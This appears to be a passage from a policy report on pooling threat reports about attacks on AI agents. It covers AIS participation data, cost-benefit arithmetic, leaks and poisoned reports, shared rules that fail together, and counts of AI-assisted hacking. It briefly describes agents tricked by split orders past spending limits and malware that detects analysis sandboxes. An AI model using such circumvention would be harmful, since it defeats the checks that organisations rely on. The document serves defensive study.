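| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
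| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* describes the inspector general's 2024 audit of the collapse in sharing after 2020. The amount shared through AIS fell by 93% in two years, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about transferring its data. CISA, which runs the service, had no strategy for recruiting or keeping participants. It stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation did not know the service existed. CISA also could not tell the auditors how much it had spent on AIS.

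The recovery in 2024 depended just as much on one member. A security platform that joined in March supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total shared would have been roughly 1.5 million items, about 40% more than in 2023, rather than almost ten times as many. By then the service cost about $1 million a month.

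None of these figures measures how many attacks AIS prevented. The participants the inspector general interviewed found it useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations asked for their views replied, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. After eight years, the published record shows how much AIS distributed but contains almost no evidence about whether it made anyone safer.

The lesson about large contributors also applies to AI agents, probably more strongly, because a handful of developers hold most of the records. The lesson about recruitment applies too. AIS was free to use and the 2015 Act protected its participants from lawsuits, yet two-thirds of them left, so free access and legal protection are evidently not enough. The overlap figures are less applicable because they concern addresses and files, which attackers change all the time, whereas a circumvention report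 describes a method that several organisations could recognise in different forms. Two members are therefore more likely to see the same technique than the same address, though nobody has measured the difference.

### Is the gain larger than the cost?

Each report takes some of every recipient's attention. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat feeds, and found that these users worried surprisingly little about missing threats. They preferred small, selective feeds because these took up less of their analysts' time.

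Suppose that, in the timing example, each organisation that splits orders loses £675, as the manufacturer did. A warning that spares 23 organisations then saves £15,525. If reading and checking a report takes £100 of staff time at each of the 50 organisations, every report costs the group £5,000, and the pool breaks even if about one report in three is as useful as this one. If each victim would lose £100,000 instead, the pool breaks even with one useful report in 460. An exchange can therefore tolerate many unhelpful reports about serious break-ins but very few about minor overspending, which is a reason to send minor cases to members as a monthly summary.

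Errors are another drawback of a shared pool. According to Vasan and colleagues, a mistake in extracting traces from the evidence causes false alarms at every recipient. A false alarm about a purchasing agent might hold up a hospital's orders for a day. Someone could also cause such a delay deliberately by submitting a poisoned report.

A leak can turn a warning into a guide for attackers. Suppose the report leaks as soon as the exchange sends it, on day nine, and others begin to use the technique, which then reaches five organisations a day. During the two days that members need to change their systems, it reaches ten more, which makes 19 in all. If 60% of the remaining 31 act, the warning protects about 19 organisations instead of 23. The pool still does more good than harm for its own members. Organisations outside the pool have no warning and now face more attackers, so an exchange that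 counted only its members' losses would underestimate the harm from a leak.

### Learning which controls fail

Even if warnings often come too late, a collection of reports can show which safeguards keep failing. Grouping reports by the control that failed can show that seemingly different problems share a flaw. In the split orders, the three $90 purchases that broke a daily budget and the deal that exceeded a lowered spending limit, the software judged an action without considering what had happened before or since. A standards body could respond with a general requirement to apply limits to totals and to recheck authority before an agent commits any money.

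Existing public databases of AI incidents rarely support this kind of analysis. Wei and Heim find that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that neither industry nor government contributes much to them. Most leading contributors to the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, come from civil society. For comparison, an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Analysts with that much coverage can be fairly confident that patterns in the reports reflect what actually happens.

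Policy updates would let members compare rules as well as failures. Suppose 20 members check each order separately, and eight of them find split orders during a year. Another 20 check the total, and two of those find any. The companies that check totals may simply be more careful in general, so the lower count wouldn't show that their rule is better. Checking totals also reveals attempts that other companies miss, so a good rule may produce more reports than a bad one. To tell which rule works, members would have to state how they searched and count attempts separately from successes.

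Regulators could use the same data to set a reporting threshold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers lack the evidence to assess the size of the threat from attacking agents. California's threshold excluded the break-in at Hugging Face. If an exchange published how many cases a year caused losses above £1,000, £100,000 and £10 million, legislators could estimate how many reports each threshold would produce. The bands would have to be broad enough to hide who had sent the reports.

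### Shared rules that fail together

If every member adopts the rule in Advisory 14, a technique that defeats the rule works against all of them. Suppose each of 50 organisations designs its own check, and each check independently has a 10% chance of failing against a new technique. On average five fail, and the chance that more than ten fail is about 1%. If all 50 use the same check, the average is still five, but there is a 10% chance that all 50 fail at once.

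A shared rule may still be the better choice, because experts can examine one rule more thoroughly than 50. If that halves its chance of failure to 5%, the average number of failures falls to 2.5. For split orders, only the average matters, since 50 small losses on one day are no worse than 50 spread over a year. For agents that control hospital supplies or electricity, simultaneous failures could do far more harm than the same number of separate ones, because nobody would be left to help.

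Attackers already exploit uniformity among security companies. These companies examine suspicious files in sandboxes, and Galloway and colleagues found that many of the sandboxes look so alike that malicious software can recognise them. Within 90 days in early 2025, they found more than 800 files on VirusTotal that contained addresses specific to such sandboxes. They interpret this as evidence of deliberate attempts to avoid analysis.

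An exchange can reduce this danger by recommending a goal and a test instead of exact wording. For example, it could ask members to ensure that a person sees every large purchase, and supply invented orders for testing this. One member might then apply a limit to total purchases over seven days, while another might give its agent a fixed monthly budget. AEGIS's format for policy updates requires publishing the exact text of each change, which makes copying easier and so discourages this variety.

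### What public counts can establish

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public record of cyberattacks in which, according to published reports, the attackers used AI or probably did. By 17 November it listed 289 attacks since January 2023. It grades 146 as confirmed, meaning a party with direct knowledge, such as the victim or the model's provider, has stated with evidence that the attackers used AI. The evidence is strong for another 110, and the remaining 33 are only suspected.

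| Year | Attacks listed | Attacks in which AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | Not given |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The record shows that such attacks happen, and that in some of them the AI carries out part of the attack rather than only advising a person. Its count of confirmed cases is a reliable minimum. It cannot show how fast attacks are increasing because, as its compilers say, it counts published reports. If there were 800 attacks in both 2025 and 2026, and 10% were published in the first year and 22% in the second, the record would show 80 and then 176, almost exactly what it does show, even though the number of attacks had stayed the same.

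The share of attacks in which AI did some of the work rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. The share is a better guide than the total because a general increase in publicity would not change it. It would still be biased if journalists and security companies preferred to write about attacks that AI carried out, which seems likely after this summer. The rise is so steep that some of it is probably real, but the record cannot show how much.

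Comparisons between models are weaker still, since only 119 of the 289 entries name a model. A ranking by number of incidents would also penalise developers for openness, because a developer that monitors its customers closely and publishes what it finds will have more entries than one that doesn't monitor them. Most entries rest on a single account, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. Longer records have similar gaps. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) studied twenty years of public reports on cyber threats and found that knowledge of which attackers pursue which victims over the long term remains fragmented because structured data is lacking.

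Such a count also could not show whether a pool works. Published incidents might fall after an exchange opened because members suffered fewer attacks or because they reported them privately instead, and might rise only because members searched harder. An exchange could learn more from a controlled test. For a minor technique like order splitting, it could send the warning to a random half of its members two weeks before the rest. Each member would then run the invented orders through its own system, and the exchange would compare how many members in each half let them through. Withholding a warning about a serious danger would be wrong, but the exchange could instead use harmless test messages, much as Galloway and colleagues did, to measure how many members receive a warning and how soon they act.

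### The influence of large members

Members that supply most of the reports also influence what everyone else regards as normal. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,853 public collections of rules for detecting malicious software. Together they contained more than 8.4 million rules, the vast majority of them duplicates, and many collections were slow to add new ones. Just 1.3% of the contributors it identified accounted for 80% of total impact, measured by how often others had adopted their rules. Galloway and colleagues similarly found that much of the shared information passed through four central companies, which they describe as possible single points of failure.

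Such concentration is partly a sign of quality, because people copy rules that work. It becomes a problem when the large contributors' interests differ from everyone else's. In an exchange for agents, a developer that supplied most of the reports might attribute failures to how customers had configured their agents. The exchange would then recommend that customers make changes, although changing the model might be easier for everyone. A hospital that submitted one report a year would have little chance of correcting that impression.

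An exchange can keep members from gaining influence by submitting more reports. It could publish how many members have seen a problem instead of how many reports it has received, so that a developer with 400 reports counts once. It could also reserve seats for deployers and victims on the body that defines its categories. SAFE could use both measures to keep its promise of independent governance. Neither measure would stop a large developer from leaving, as the biggest contributor to AIS did, so the exchange would also need enough reports from other sources to continue without that developer.
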